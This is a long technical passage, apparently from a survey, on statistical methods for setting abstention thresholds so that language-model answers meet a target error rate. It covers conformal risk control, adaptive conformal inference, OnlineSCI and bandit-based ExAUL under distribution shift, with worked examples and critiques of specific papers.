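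Wang and colleagues tested COIN with five language models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, averaging results over 100 random splits of the data. With Qwen2.5-14B and a target error rate of 15%, 14.2% of accepted answers were wrong on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, and 12.6% on TriviaQA. When they used only a tenth of the data for calibration, these error rates fell to 13.1% and 10.2%, because less data means a wider margin. On CommonsenseQA at the same target, COIN kept 85% of the correct answers, while an earlier method called conformal alignment kept 49%. This target was fairly easy to meet because the model's base error rate on CommonsenseQA was about 16.5%, so COIN had to remove only a few errors.

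### Turning the ratio into a sum

Another way to avoid the random denominator is to require the excess, which is the number of wrong accepted answers minus α times the number of accepted answers, to be zero or less on average. This works because the excess is a sum over questions. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* credits a method called LEC with introducing this constraint for selective prediction, and combines the constraint with conformal risk control.

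The exact guarantee doesn't carry over to the combination, because rejecting a correct answer raises the excess and step 4 of the proof still fails. The paper therefore requires the calibration excess to be low enough at the chosen threshold and at every stricter one, with a safety margin of about 1 − α answers. This rules out a threshold that looks good only by chance.

In the example with four thresholds, the excess is −8, −7, −6 and −10 from strictest to most lenient. The margin is 0.95, so all four pass and the system can use τ = 0.6, which answers twice as many questions as COIN's choice. Here too the range has to start at a threshold that accepts enough answers, because it takes 19 correct ones to reach an excess of −0.95.

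The guarantee is only asymptotic, however, so an operator can't use it to determine how far above the target selective risk might be with 1,000 questions. In experiments with two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters and a target of 15%, average selective risk was 14.3% on CoQA, a set of conversational questions, and 13.8% on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions. The answer rates were 46.2% and 58.7%, or 6.1 and 7.4 percentage points higher than with a Hoeffding bound.

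### E-values

Bai and Jin get an exact guarantee in expectation by a different route, which they call SCoRE. For each new answer, the system computes a non-negative number E, called a risk-adjusted e-value. Let L be 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. The system doesn't know L, but it has to construct E so that the expected value of L × E is at most 1. It then accepts the answer if E ≥ 1/α. Whenever it accepts, 1 ≤ αE, so

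$$P(\text{wrong and accepted})=\mathbb{E}\big[L\cdot\mathbf 1\{E\ge 1/\alpha\}\big]\le\alpha\,\mathbb{E}[L\,E]\le\alpha$$

A simple e-value shows how this can work. For a fixed threshold τ, let E be (n + 1)/(W(τ) + 1) if the new answer's score is at least τ, and zero otherwise. If the new answer is wrong and scores at least τ, then W(τ) + 1 is the number of such answers in the pool of n + 1. Under exchangeability, the chance that the new answer is one of them is that number divided by n + 1. Multiplying this chance by E gives 1, so L × E averages at most 1. The condition E ≥ 1/α is then the same as the condition in conformal risk control.

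For selective risk, the system needs a batch of new questions. With m questions in the batch, a standard rule from multiple testing accepts k answers if each has an e-value of at least m/(αk). For the simple e-value this amounts to

$$\frac{(W(\tau)+1)/(n+1)}{k/m}\le\alpha$$

The numerator estimates the joint error rate from the calibration set, and the denominator is the answer rate in the new batch. Suppose 19 of 999 calibration answers are wrong and score at least τ, so the numerator is 2%. If 100 of 200 new answers score at least τ, the ratio is 4%, which is below the 5% target, so the system can release all 100. If only 70 do, the ratio is 5.7%, and the system releases none.

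SCoRE controls the false discovery rate assuming only exchangeability, and it doesn't need a confidence bound for each threshold. L can also be any loss between 0 and 1, such as how far an AI-written radiology report departs from an expert's. But a user who has just asked a question usually won't wait for 199 other questions to arrive.

### How a stream violates the assumptions

All of these methods assume that new questions resemble the calibration questions and that the model still produces its answers and scores the same way. They also assume that the operator chooses the threshold once, from labels that didn't depend on the system's earlier decisions. A live system can violate all of these assumptions within weeks.

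If the questions drift, the next question is no longer equally likely to be any member of the pool, so the second step of the proof fails. Because the threshold is fixed, it cannot adjust to the drift.

Repeatedly rechecking the threshold can also break the guarantee. An operator might add new labelled questions every week, recompute the 95% bound and lower the threshold as soon as a more lenient one passes. Each bound is valid on a date fixed in advance, but this operator lets the data determine the date. The weekly datasets overlap, so the chance of at least one false bound in a year is lower than the 93% for independent checks, but it is still above 5%. If the checks went on forever, it would reach 100%. Dividing δ among 52 weekly checks restores the guarantee for a year, but it raises the bound for 8 errors in 300 answers from 4.8% to 6.9%. Later methods replace these bounds with ones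 that hold at all times.

The system's decisions also determine which answers get labeled. Under accepted-only feedback, a system running at τ = 0.8 in the earlier example gets labels only for the 300 answers it accepts. These labels are enough to evaluate a threshold of 0.9 but not one of 0.7, because the 120 answers that score between 0.7 and 0.8 have no labels.

Pooling labels from different periods can also mislead. Suppose the system handles 1,000 questions at τ = 0.9 and then 1,000 similar ones at τ = 0.8. It collects 200 labels with 2 errors in the first period and 300 with 8 errors in the second, so 2.0% of the pooled answers are wrong. But selective risk at τ = 0.8 is 2.7%, the error rate in the second period alone. The pool contains too many high-scoring answers because the system collected labels for answers scoring above 0.9 in both periods, but for those scoring between 0.8 and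 0.9 only in the second. Users can add to the dependence by rewording a question after an "I don't know" until they get an answer.

### When the model's settings change

A guarantee can also fail when the questions stay the same. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, changed quantisation and temperature, two settings that operators often adjust after calibration. Quantisation stores the model's weights at lower precision to save memory, and temperature controls how sharply the model concentrates its probability on the most likely options.

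Temperature is the clearest example of why this matters. Suppose a model gives two options probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.5, it gives them about 0.94 and 0.06. A system that abstains below a threshold of 0.9 would withhold the first option at a temperature of 1 and release it at 0.5, though the answer is no more likely to be right.

The audit covered eight models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, four benchmarks with fixed lists of labels, and twelve configurations (three precision levels at each of four temperatures). The researchers built prediction sets that should contain the correct label 90% of the time. In the main test, they deployed each model at 4-bit precision and a temperature of 0.5, and calibrated it under each of the twelve configurations in turn. The table shows how often the sets contained the correct label, averaged over the eight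 models.

| Benchmark | Same settings | Different settings, average | Different settings, worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (hard exam questions) | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
| DBpedia-14 (topic classification) | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% |

On the fourth benchmark, choosing actions on a phone, the average loss was only a few points. Results also differed by model. On DBpedia-14, with precision fixed at 4 bits and results averaged over deployment temperatures, the worst calibration setting gave 89% for one model and 22% for another.

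These figures are for prediction sets, so they don't show how much an abstaining system's error rate would rise. The audit also can't fully separate the two causes, because both precision and temperature varied across the calibration settings. Still, a drop from 90% to 51% with the same model and the same kind of questions is very large, and a test that keeps the settings fixed would miss it.

An operator who knows the new settings can recalibrate. For operators who don't, Doula and Mühlhäuser calibrate under each of twelve configurations and use the most cautious threshold. This brought nearly all combinations of model and benchmark back to 90% coverage, but made the sets larger. An abstaining system can do the same by using the highest τ, which makes it withhold more answers. This protects only against configurations that the operator included in the calibration.

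### Reweighting the calibration set

If only the mix of questions changes, an operator can sometimes restore the guarantee without new labels. In 2019, Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues proposed weighting each calibration question x by r(x), how many times more common x is among the new questions than among the old ones. The rank argument then still works, except that the new question's chance of being any given member of the pool is proportional to that member's weight.

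In the earlier example of 1,000 accepted answers, medicine grew from 10% to 30% of the total, so each medical answer gets a weight of 3 and each general one a weight of about 0.78. The weighted error rate is 9%, which tells the operator that the threshold is too low before any new labels arrive. However, the estimate depends heavily on only 100 medical answers. A standard formula for effective sample size, the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, gives 692 instead of 1,000.

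Reweighting assumes that the same question still has the same chance of a wrong answer. This assumption fails if the facts change, as when a country elects a new prime minister and the model keeps naming the old one. It also fails for the changes in the audit above, where the mix of questions was constant. Every weight would be 1, so reweighting would have no effect.

The weights are also hard to estimate for text. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, convert each question into 384 numbers that represent its meaning and train a classifier to tell old questions from new ones. If there are equally many of each, and the classifier estimates that a question is three times as likely to be new as old, its weight is 3. When the two groups look very different, the new question's own weight can be so large relative to the others that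 the only valid prediction set is the one containing every label. To prevent this, they replace the new question's weight with the largest weight in the calibration set, which gives up the exact guarantee. Coverage can then fall short of the target by an amount that depends on how much the distribution of scores differs between the two groups, which nobody can measure without labels for the new questions.

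They tested the method on multiple-choice questions from 17 subjects, calibrating on one subject and testing on another for all 272 ordered pairs. With a target of 90%, ordinary conformal prediction fell well short on some pairs for all 16 models, and for several models it fell short on more than half the pairs. Reweighting raised the median for every model and helped most where the shortfall was largest, but some pairs stayed below 90%.

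The method needs a batch of unlabelled questions from the new subject before it can set a threshold. In a stream that keeps drifting, the operator would have to keep collecting batches and refitting the classifier. Lin and colleagues note that this version would need new theory because the weights would change over time.

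## Adjusting the threshold after every accepted answer

Unlike reweighting, adaptive conformal inference doesn't need a sample of the new questions or an estimate of how they differ from the old ones. After each result it adjusts a setting slightly, becoming more cautious after a mistake and more lenient otherwise. This keeps the long-run error rate near the target however the questions change.

### The original method for prediction sets

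Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, developed the method for prediction sets. Ordinary conformal prediction builds every set for the same miss rate α. They replace α with a working level α_t and change it after each prediction:

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma(\alpha-\text{miss}_t)$$

Here miss_t is 1 if the set missed the correct label and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. With α = 10% and γ = 0.005, the value they used, a miss lowers the working level by 0.0045, which makes the next set larger. A hit raises it by 0.0005, so nine hits cancel one miss. If the working level drops below 0, the set contains every label and can't miss. If it rises above 1, the set is empty and must miss. In both cases the next update moves the level back, so it never leaves the range from 0 to 1 by more than one step.

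This is all the proof needs. Adding up T updates gives α_{T+1} − α_1 = γ(αT − number of misses). The left side is bounded, so

$$\left|\frac{\text{misses}}{T}-\alpha\right|\le\frac{\max\{\alpha_1,1-\alpha_1\}+\gamma}{\gamma T}$$

With the settings above and a starting value of α_1 = 10%, the miss rate is within 18.1 percentage points of the target after 1,000 predictions and within 1.8 points after 10,000. These bounds hold wherever the data come from, even if an opponent chooses the questions.

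Gibbs and Candès tried the method on the daily volatility of 12 stocks and measured how often their sets contained the true value over 500-day windows. They show four stocks on which a fixed level clearly failed. One was Fannie Mae, where the fixed level's sets missed the volatility of the 2008 financial crisis. With the adaptive level, coverage on all four stayed as close to 90% as it would if each set independently had a 90% chance of containing the true value.

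*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this guarantee weaker than the usual one because it holds only on average over the stream. A method can also meet it with useless sets. For example, a method that returned every label for nine questions and an empty set for the tenth would have a miss rate of exactly 10%.

### Two versions for abstention

An abstaining system can move its threshold τ directly. The sign of the update then has to flip, because a higher τ makes the system more cautious, whereas a higher α_t makes it less cautious. The simplest version updates after every question and counts an abstention as no error:

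$$\tau_{t+1}=\tau_t+\gamma(e_t-\alpha),\qquad e_t=\begin{cases}1&\text{if answer }t\text{ is wrong and accepted}\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

This version controls the joint error rate, so "the joint rule" is a convenient name for it. OnlineSCI, the algorithm of Humbert and colleagues, changes the threshold only when the system accepts an answer:

$$\tau_{t+1}=\begin{cases}\tau_t+\gamma(\text{error}_t-\alpha)&\text{if the system accepts answer }t\\\tau_t&\text{if it abstains}\end{cases}$$

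OnlineSCI controls selective risk. Neither version needs to know whether a withheld answer was right, so both work with accepted-only feedback.

The table shows both versions on ten invented questions, with a target of 10%, a step size of 0.05 and a starting threshold of 0.600. An accepted mistake raises the threshold by 0.045, and an accepted correct answer lowers it by 0.005. An abstention lowers the threshold by 0.005 under the joint rule and leaves it unchanged under OnlineSCI.

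| Question | Score | Model's answer | Joint rule | New τ | OnlineSCI | New τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | Right | Accepts | 0.595 | Accepts | 0.595 |
| 2 | 0.62 | Wrong | Accepts | 0.640 | Accepts | 0.640 |
| 3 | 0.50 | Wrong | Abstains | 0.635 | Abstains | 0.640 |
| 4 | 0.70 | Wrong | Accepts | 0.680 | Accepts | 0.685 |
| 5 | 0.40 | Right | Abstains | 0.675 | Abstains | 0.685 |
| 6 | 0.55 | Wrong | Abstains | 0.670 | Abstains | 0.685 |
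| 7 | 0.68 | Wrong | Accepts | 0.715 | Abstains | 0.685 |
| 8 | 0.95 | Right | Accepts | 0.710 | Accepts | 0.680 |
| 9 | 0.70 | Right | Abstains | 0.705 | Accepts | 0.675 |
| 10 | 0.85 | Right | Accepts | 0.700 | Accepts | 0.670 |

The two versions first differ at question 7. The joint rule has lowered its threshold after three abstentions, so it accepts a wrong answer that OnlineSCI withholds. After ten questions, each version has accepted six answers, of which three are wrong under the joint rule and two under OnlineSCI. Both error rates are far above 10%, which is unsurprising after so few questions.

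### Adding up the updates

The final thresholds in the table can be worked out without following each step. Under OnlineSCI, every accepted mistake adds γ(1 − α) to the threshold and every accepted correct answer subtracts γα. After N accepted answers, therefore,

$$\tau_{\text{final}}=\tau_1+\gamma\,(\text{wrong accepted answers}-\alpha N)$$

The term in brackets is the excess from the definition of selective risk. In the table, the excess is 2 − 0.1 × 6 = 1.4, so the threshold is 0.600 + 0.05 × 1.4 = 0.670. Any change in the excess moves the threshold by 0.05 times that amount.

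A limit on the threshold is therefore a limit on the excess. Let B be the highest possible score, which is 1 for token probability and self-consistency. Once τ is above B, the system accepts nothing and the threshold stops moving. The last accepted mistake can carry it past B by less than one step, so it never exceeds B + γ. If it starts at 0 or higher, dividing by γN gives

$$\text{selective risk}\le\alpha+\frac{B+\gamma}{\gamma N}$$

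If the threshold has fallen below 0, OnlineSCI raises it after the next accepted answer, even if that answer is correct. This counts some correct answers as errors, so the bound still holds.

With B = 1 and γ = 0.05, the second term is 21/N, so the system can make at most 21 mistakes beyond its allowance of αN, however long it runs. For a 10% target, that means at most 121 wrong answers among the first 1,000 accepted, or 12.1%. After only 100 accepted answers, the bound is a weak 31%. A higher starting threshold tightens the bound because the threshold has less room to rise. Starting at 0.6 allows fewer than nine extra mistakes.

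The bound for the joint rule follows from the same sum, with N replaced by T, the total number of questions. After 1,000 questions, at most 121 accepted answers are wrong, as before. If the system abstained often, selective risk could be much higher than 12.1%.

Neither proof assumes exchangeability, and neither assumes that a higher threshold lowers the error rate. The second assumption was the obstacle to controlling selective risk with a fixed calibration set. The bounds would hold even if the confidence scores were random, though the system would then have to withhold many correct answers to meet them.

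### When the model is always wrong

If the model gets every question wrong for a while, perhaps because the database it consults has gone down, the two versions fail in opposite ways.

Under the joint rule, each accepted mistake raises the threshold by 0.045 and each abstention lowers it by 0.005. Nine abstentions therefore offset one mistake, which lets the system keep answering. Over a long run, it answers about 10% of the questions and gets all of those wrong. Its joint error rate is on target at 10%, but its selective risk is 100%.

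OnlineSCI gives no such credit. Nine accepted mistakes raise its threshold from 0.600 to 1.005, above any possible score. The system then abstains on every question, and because it updates only on accepted answers, the threshold stays at 1.005 permanently, even if someone repairs the database an hour later. In practice, the system can get stuck sooner, since the threshold only has to pass the highest score the model actually produces.

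Humbert and colleagues prove that any method guaranteed to keep selective risk near α on every possible stream must stop answering on some of them. Suppose an opponent makes every accepted answer wrong, so that selective risk is 100% from the first accepted answer onwards. The guarantee bounds selective risk by α plus a remainder that shrinks to zero as accepted answers accumulate. If the system kept accepting answers, this bound would eventually fall below 100%, so the system must stop before then.

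A good model can also end up abstaining on every question through bad luck. If enough of its first few accepted answers are wrong, the threshold passes the top of the range before correct answers can lower it. Humbert and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, this has a nonzero probability even when the source of the questions doesn't change.

The proposed remedy is to restart when the threshold passes B. The operator treats everything seen so far as a new calibration set, estimates a starting threshold from it, and replays the old data with various step sizes. The operator then picks the step size that yielded the largest number of correct answers among those that kept the replayed error rate below 1.2α. In a simulation with 500 labelled examples, this procedure did better than most of the fixed settings tested and came close to the ideal one.

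However, each restart increases the limit on extra mistakes. With γ = 0.05, five restarts raise it from 21 to 126. The proof of unavoidable silence implies that a system that restarts without limit has no guarantee that holds for every stream. Accepted-only feedback makes restarting even harder, because a silent system collects no labels that could show whether the model has recovered.

### Choosing the step size

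A larger step size γ lets the threshold respond faster to changes but makes it less steady when nothing has changed. Gibbs and Candès derive a bound that is smallest when γ is proportional to the square root of how far the ideal level moves between rounds. An operator doesn't know that distance, so the bound mainly supports using larger steps when questions change faster. Gibbs and Candès chose γ = 0.005 because it kept the level fairly stable while still letting it follow the shifts in their data. With much smaller steps, the method behaved like one with a fixed level.

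For OnlineSCI there is a further complication, which the table shows for a 10% target and scores between 0 and 1.

| Step size γ | Rise after an accepted mistake | Bound on extra mistakes | Possible excess after 1,000 accepted answers | Mistakes in a row from τ = 0.6 to silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.0045 | 201 | 20.1 points | 89 |
| 0.05 | 0.045 | 21 | 2.1 points | 9 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 3 | 0.3 points | 1 |

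The largest step has by far the tightest bound, but no operator would want to use it, because one mistake would make the system stop answering. A tight bound of this kind is therefore weak evidence that a setting is sensible, since it comes partly from how easily the system stops answering.

Humbert and colleagues estimated how often OnlineSCI stops within 1,000 rounds, using 1,000 simulated datasets for each of 1,000 combinations of settings. It stopped more often when the early steps were larger and when the steps shrank more slowly. It generally stopped less often when the starting threshold was high, probably because it accepted only very safe cases while its steps were still large.

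### Steps that shrink

With a constant step, the threshold τ never converges. Even if the questions come from an unchanging source and τ has reached the right value, the next mistake moves it by 0.045, which also changes the instantaneous error rate.

Humbert and colleagues therefore let the steps shrink, as Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates had done for ordinary prediction sets. The step after the j-th accepted answer is

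$$\gamma_j=\frac{c}{j^{\beta}},\qquad \tfrac12<\beta<1$$

Because β is below 1, the steps add up to infinity, so the threshold can reach the right value from any starting point as long as the system keeps accepting answers. The squares of the steps have a finite sum because β is above ½, so the random fluctuations die out. The step size depends on the number of accepted answers rather than the number of questions because otherwise the steps would shrink during a long run of abstentions, when the system gets no new information.

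With such steps and an unchanging source of questions, the threshold converges to the value at which selective risk equals α, so the instantaneous error rate approaches α. This also requires the system's estimates of its chance of being right to approach the true probability. Humbert and colleagues recommend β = ¾. The part of the gap due to the threshold then shrinks roughly as t^(−1/4), so halving it takes about 16 times as many questions.

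Convergence can fail if the system stops answering early, so the result holds except with the probability that this happens. It can also fail if the target is too low for any threshold to meet. For example, if even the model's most reliable answers are wrong 5% of the time, no threshold gives a selective risk of 3%.

Shrinking steps also weaken the guarantee for arbitrary streams. The bound becomes

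$$\text{selective risk}\le\alpha+\frac{B+\gamma_1}{N\gamma_N}$$

With B = 1, c = 0.5 and β = ¾, the last term is 3/N^(1/4), which is 53 percentage points after 1,000 accepted answers and 30 after 10,000. A constant step of 0.05 gives 2.1 points after 1,000 accepted answers. The term 3/N^(1/4) falls to that level only after more than 400 million accepted answers.

The weaker bound reflects how much more slowly the threshold adjusts. After 10,000 accepted answers, the step has shrunk to 0.0005. If the questions then become harder and the threshold needs to rise by 0.1, the rise takes more than 220 accepted mistakes, compared with three at a constant step of 0.05. Shrinking steps therefore suit a stable stream. Humbert and colleagues suggest restarting when a separate test detects a change in the stream, and they leave convergence under drift to future work.

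### OnlineSCI's classification experiments

In the simulation with two overlapping classes of points described earlier, Humbert and colleagues used a starting threshold of 0.8 and steps of 0.5/j^(3/4). One version of OnlineSCI used a classifier trained once on 10 points, and another retrained its classifier after every round. Selective risk approached 10% for both, and the bound on errors held even with the poor classifier trained on only 10 points, as the proof guarantees. But only the version that kept retraining reached the best threshold, and it accepted many more correct answers.

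Retraining used the true label of every point, including those on which the system had abstained. A system that receives feedback only on accepted answers couldn't do this and would have to keep its score fixed or improve it some other way.

They also adapted DtACI, a later method of Gibbs and Candès that combines several step sizes, to update only on accepted points. Its selective risk also stayed near 10%, but its threshold kept fluctuating and its instantaneous error rate did not settle at the target. An operator who looked only at the cumulative error rate would see no difference between the two methods.

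With the settings in this simulation, OnlineSCI has a high risk of ceasing to accept any points. The first step is so large that a mistake on either of the first two accepted points raises the threshold above 1. For a classifier that knows the exact class probabilities, this would happen in about 22% of runs, even though the starting threshold of 0.8 is almost exactly right. The published curves come from individual simulated datasets on which the method kept accepting points, so they show how OnlineSCI behaves when this early failure does not occur.

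Results were similar on photographs. The researchers trained a small neural network on 10,000 images and then tested it on a stream of 2,000 pictures of deer and cats. OnlineSCI kept the error rate of accepted labels close to 10%, while ordinary adaptive conformal inference with single-label sets exceeded 10%. None of these experiments used a language model.

### Weighting similar questions

The threshold could also depend on the topic of the current question. *PromptShift-CRC* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) studied how much this adds, using a method that predicts an upper limit for the risk of the next response. The risk might be 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. The method computes the limit from the risks of past responses and gives more weight to those whose prompts resemble the new one. If no past prompt resembles the new one, it relies more on the most recent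 prompts. When the predicted limit is too high, the system can abstain or ask for human review.

After each response, the method adjusts a working level exactly as Gibbs and Candès do, and it counts a violation whenever the actual risk exceeds the predicted limit. Opoku and Banahene prove that the long-run violation rate obeys the same bound for every choice of weights. The proof uses only what happens when the level leaves the range from 0 to 1. Below 0 the limit is infinite, so no violation can occur, and above 1 a violation is certain. Neither fact depends on the weights, so meeting the long-run target is not evidence that a weighting scheme is good.

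Weights can still matter in the short run. If the level is fixed and risks are independent given the prompts, the chance of a violation exceeds α by at most a penalty that grows with the weight on past prompts whose risks are distributed differently from the new prompt's. Putting more weight on similar prompts reduces the penalty, but the limit then depends on fewer examples and becomes noisier.

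The practical benefit was small. Opoku and Banahene built streams from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model answering MMLU and TruthfulQA, two question-answering benchmarks, and from GPT-2 continuing prompts that tend to elicit toxic text. Every online method reached the long-run target. They also compared PromptShift-CRC with an unweighted adaptive method run on past windows of various lengths. At equally tight limits, average violation rates after a shift differed by at most 0.55 percentage points. DtACI did as well or better in most settings, and tests designed in advance to favour the weights showed no consistent gain. PromptShift-CRC's one advantage was that it performed like a window of middling quality without anyone having to choose the window's length.

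These violation rates count every prompt, including those that would trigger an abstention. They are not selective risks, so the experiments don't show how often a user would have received a wrong answer.

### Tests with a reversed sign

*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) compared fixed and adaptive thresholds on six open language models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The tasks included picking out names in a text and answering trivia questions. Each adaptive run started from the fixed threshold and used a step size of 0.01.

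In a test of gradual change, Kotte calibrated on the first 60% of each dataset in its original order, such as publication order for news articles, and tested on the rest. Fixed thresholds missed the target in 15 of 25 settings and adaptive ones in 1 of 25. In a second test, Kotte calibrated on one dataset and deployed on another, for example moving from news reports to social media posts. Both methods missed a 10% target in 14 of 16 runs, and changing the step size didn't change that count. Kotte concludes that adaptive conformal inference helps with gradual change but not when a new domain is too hard for the model.

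The adaptive results don't support this conclusion, because the update has the wrong sign. Kotte's system answers when the score is at least the threshold, as here, but the printed update is

$$\tau_{t+1}=\tau_t+\gamma(\alpha-e_t)$$

An accepted mistake therefore lowers the threshold and makes the system answer more. The same update appears in the accompanying text, in the appendix's pseudocode, and in a theorem there, under the name "the implemented update". The error probably arose because Gibbs and Candès write their update with α first, which is correct for a working level, where lower means more cautious, but wrong for a confidence threshold.

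With this sign, the updates move the threshold away from the correct value. If the joint error rate is above 10%, the threshold falls, the system accepts more wrong answers, and the threshold falls further. If the joint error rate is below 10%, the threshold keeps rising. Over a long stream, the system will tend to answer either almost everything or almost nothing.

The appendix results fit this pattern. In 8 of the 16 runs across datasets, the adaptive system abstained on 10% of inputs or fewer, and its error rate was within two percentage points of the model's base error rate. In five other runs, it abstained on at least 75% of inputs. Only two runs met the target, and in both the system abstained on every input.

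In one run, the 3-billion-parameter model, moved from news to social media, abstained on 1% of inputs and had a joint error rate of about 52%. The joint rule with the correct sign allows at most 101 extra mistakes at this step size. That limit would keep the joint error rate below 30% even if the stream contained only 40% of the social media dataset, about 515 items.

The effect of the step size also suggests that the sign in the threshold update was reversed. As Kotte raised the step size γ from 0.001 to 0.1, average abstention fell from 59% to 26%. The models' base error rates on the new datasets ranged from 40% to 84%, so larger steps in the right direction should generally have made the system abstain sooner.

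The 14 failures out of 16 for adaptive thresholds are therefore evidence about a faulty update. Kotte attributes them to getting feedback only on accepted answers and proves a general impossibility result for that setting, but the runs don't illustrate this result, which needs to be assessed separately. The sign in the update doesn't affect the fixed thresholds, so their 14 failures do show how badly a threshold can transfer to a new dataset.

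Correcting the sign might not change the number of violations much. The joint rule would bring the joint error rate towards 10%, but Kotte scores each run by selective risk, which is higher than the joint error rate whenever the system abstains. OnlineSCI would be the more suitable method to test, though it too would have to withhold many answers, because every model's base error rate was far above the target. A different kind of monitor, which sees feedback on every answer, had no violations on the same 16 runs, so it was possible to meet the target.

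The result for gradual change is harder to interpret. Kotte labels it as coming from "the original run", which may have used different code. If that run had the same reversed sign, some of its 24 successes could be systems that had stopped answering, since a system that answers nothing can't miss its target. The count of 15 failures for fixed thresholds may also be too high, because Kotte says that an earlier version of the code searched for thresholds without the fixed testing order that makes the search valid. So the comparison of 15 failures with 1 is poor evidence for adaptive thresholds until someone repeats it with the correct sign and reports the answer rates.

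## Learning the threshold from user ratings when questions may be adversarial

OnlineSCI keeps a single threshold and moves it slightly after each accepted answer. ExAUL, the method of Lee and colleagues, instead assigns a probability to each of 1,000 thresholds, draws one at random for each question, and updates the probabilities as results come in. Like OnlineSCI, it works with feedback on accepted answers only. *From Bandit Regret to FDR Control*, an earlier version of the work by Lee, Jung and Park, uses the name ExSUL for the method and "false discovery rate" for selective risk.

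### Why the system draws at random

ExAUL's guarantee holds against an adaptive adversary, which can base each question and reference answer on all earlier questions and decisions. The adversary may even know the algorithm, and therefore the current probability of every threshold, but it has to choose the question before the system draws the threshold. The guarantee also covers ordinary users who reword a question after an abstention.

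If the system picked its thresholds by a fixed formula, the opponent could work out each decision in advance. It could then choose questions so that the model was wrong every time the system answered and right every time the system abstained.

Suppose a mistake gives a loss of 1 and an abstention a loss of 0.05. If the system answers a share p of these questions, its average loss is p + 0.05(1 − p). Always answering would have given an average loss of p, and always abstaining 0.05. The system therefore loses at least 0.0475 per question more than the better of these two policies, whatever p is. Its regret, which is its total loss minus that of the best single threshold in hindsight, grows in proportion to the number of questions. *Explore no more* (Neu, 2015) cites this as a well-known limit on all deterministic learners. A deterministic system can still limit selective risk, as OnlineSCI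 does by ceasing to answer, but it can't also keep regret low.

### Thresholds as slot machines

In a bandit problem, a player repeatedly chooses among several slot machines, or "arms", and sees only the result of the one chosen. In the adversarial version, an opponent may set the results to anything. ExAUL treats each threshold as an arm. The thresholds are evenly spaced from 0 to 1, and all scores are strictly below 1, so choosing the top threshold always means abstaining.

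The system needs a loss for each outcome. Lee and colleagues combine a penalty for abstaining with a penalty for errors, and weight the error penalty by λ, which they set to √T for a stream of T questions. With 30,000 questions, λ is about 173. The table shows the resulting losses.

| Outcome | Loss | Value at α = 5%, T = 30,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted answer, right | 0 | 0 |
| Accepted answer, wrong | λ / (1 + λ) | 0.994 |
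| Abstention | (1 + λα) / (1 + λ) | 0.055 |

The loss for an abstention is α + 1/λ times the loss for a mistake. This ratio corresponds to c in Chow's rule, so the threshold that minimizes the loss is not necessarily the one that lets the model answer the most questions at the target error rate.

### From low regret to low selective risk

Lee and colleagues prove that any method with low regret under this loss also has a low excess of wrong accepted answers over the target. Let N be the number of accepted answers. Slightly shortened, the proof runs as follows:

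1. One of the available thresholds always abstains. Its total loss is T(1 + λα)/(1 + λ), whatever the opponent does.
2. The system pays for T − N abstentions and for its accepted mistakes. These add up to (T − N + λ(excess + αT))/(1 + λ).
3. Subtracting the first total from the second leaves (λ × excess − N)/(1 + λ).
4. The best threshold in hindsight does at least as well as always abstaining, so this difference can't be larger than the regret.

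Rearranging gives

$$\text{excess}\le\frac{N}{\lambda}+\Big(1+\frac1\lambda\Big)\,\text{regret}$$

With λ = √T, the first term is at most √T, or about 173 wrong answers in a stream of 30,000. If regret also grows in proportion to √T, the excess does too, so the excess per question shrinks towards zero. The proof doesn't assume that questions come from a stable source or that high-scoring answers are more often right. It holds however the system gets its feedback, as long as regret is low.

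Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, argue that regret loses much of its meaning when the opponent adapts. Regret compares the system with a fixed choice on the questions the opponent actually asked, but the opponent might have asked different questions if the system had made that choice all along. They also show that no bandit algorithm can guarantee a good result under a comparison that accounts for this, because an opponent could punish the system forever for its first move. The lemma avoids the problem because always abstaining has the same loss on any questions, but the objection does apply to the claim that ExAUL performs almost as well as the best threshold would have.

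Ramalingam, Kiyani and Roth (2025) observe in *The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction* that low regret on the pinball loss, which underlies the adaptive method of Gibbs and Candès, doesn't guarantee useful coverage on adversarial streams. The pinball loss depends on how far a set's cut-off is from the correct label's score, so a method whose sets always just miss the correct label would have almost no loss and a miss rate of 100%. The loss in ExAUL counts each mistake in full, which is why its sum contains the excess.

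*Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (Yang, Kim and Park, 2026) uses the same strategy for prediction sets when the system learns the correct label only if the set contains it. Their lemma is circular because it bounds the miss rate minus α by the regret per question plus a remainder that, written out in full, contains the miss rate minus α. Comparing their method with one that always returns every label, as in the proof above, gives a valid bound. But that bound implies that low regret eventually pushes the miss rate to zero instead of α, so the sets would be larger than necessary.

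### Exponential weights and Exp3-IX

The remaining task is to keep regret low, which a standard method called exponential weights does when there is full feedback. It gives each threshold a weight of exp(−η × its total loss so far) and draws thresholds with probabilities proportional to their weights. The learning rate η controls how fast the probabilities change. ExAUL uses η = 0.015 for 30,000 questions, so a threshold whose total loss is 100 lower than another's is about 4.5 times as likely to be drawn.

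In a bandit problem, the player has to estimate the losses of the arms it didn't choose. The Exp3 method divides the observed loss by the probability of the chosen arm and records zero for all the others. An arm that the player chooses 1% of the time then gets 100 times its loss in 1% of rounds, so its estimate is right on average. But the estimates are very noisy. If the system draws a threshold that had a 0.1% probability, and that threshold accepts a wrong answer, the recorded loss is nearly 1,000.

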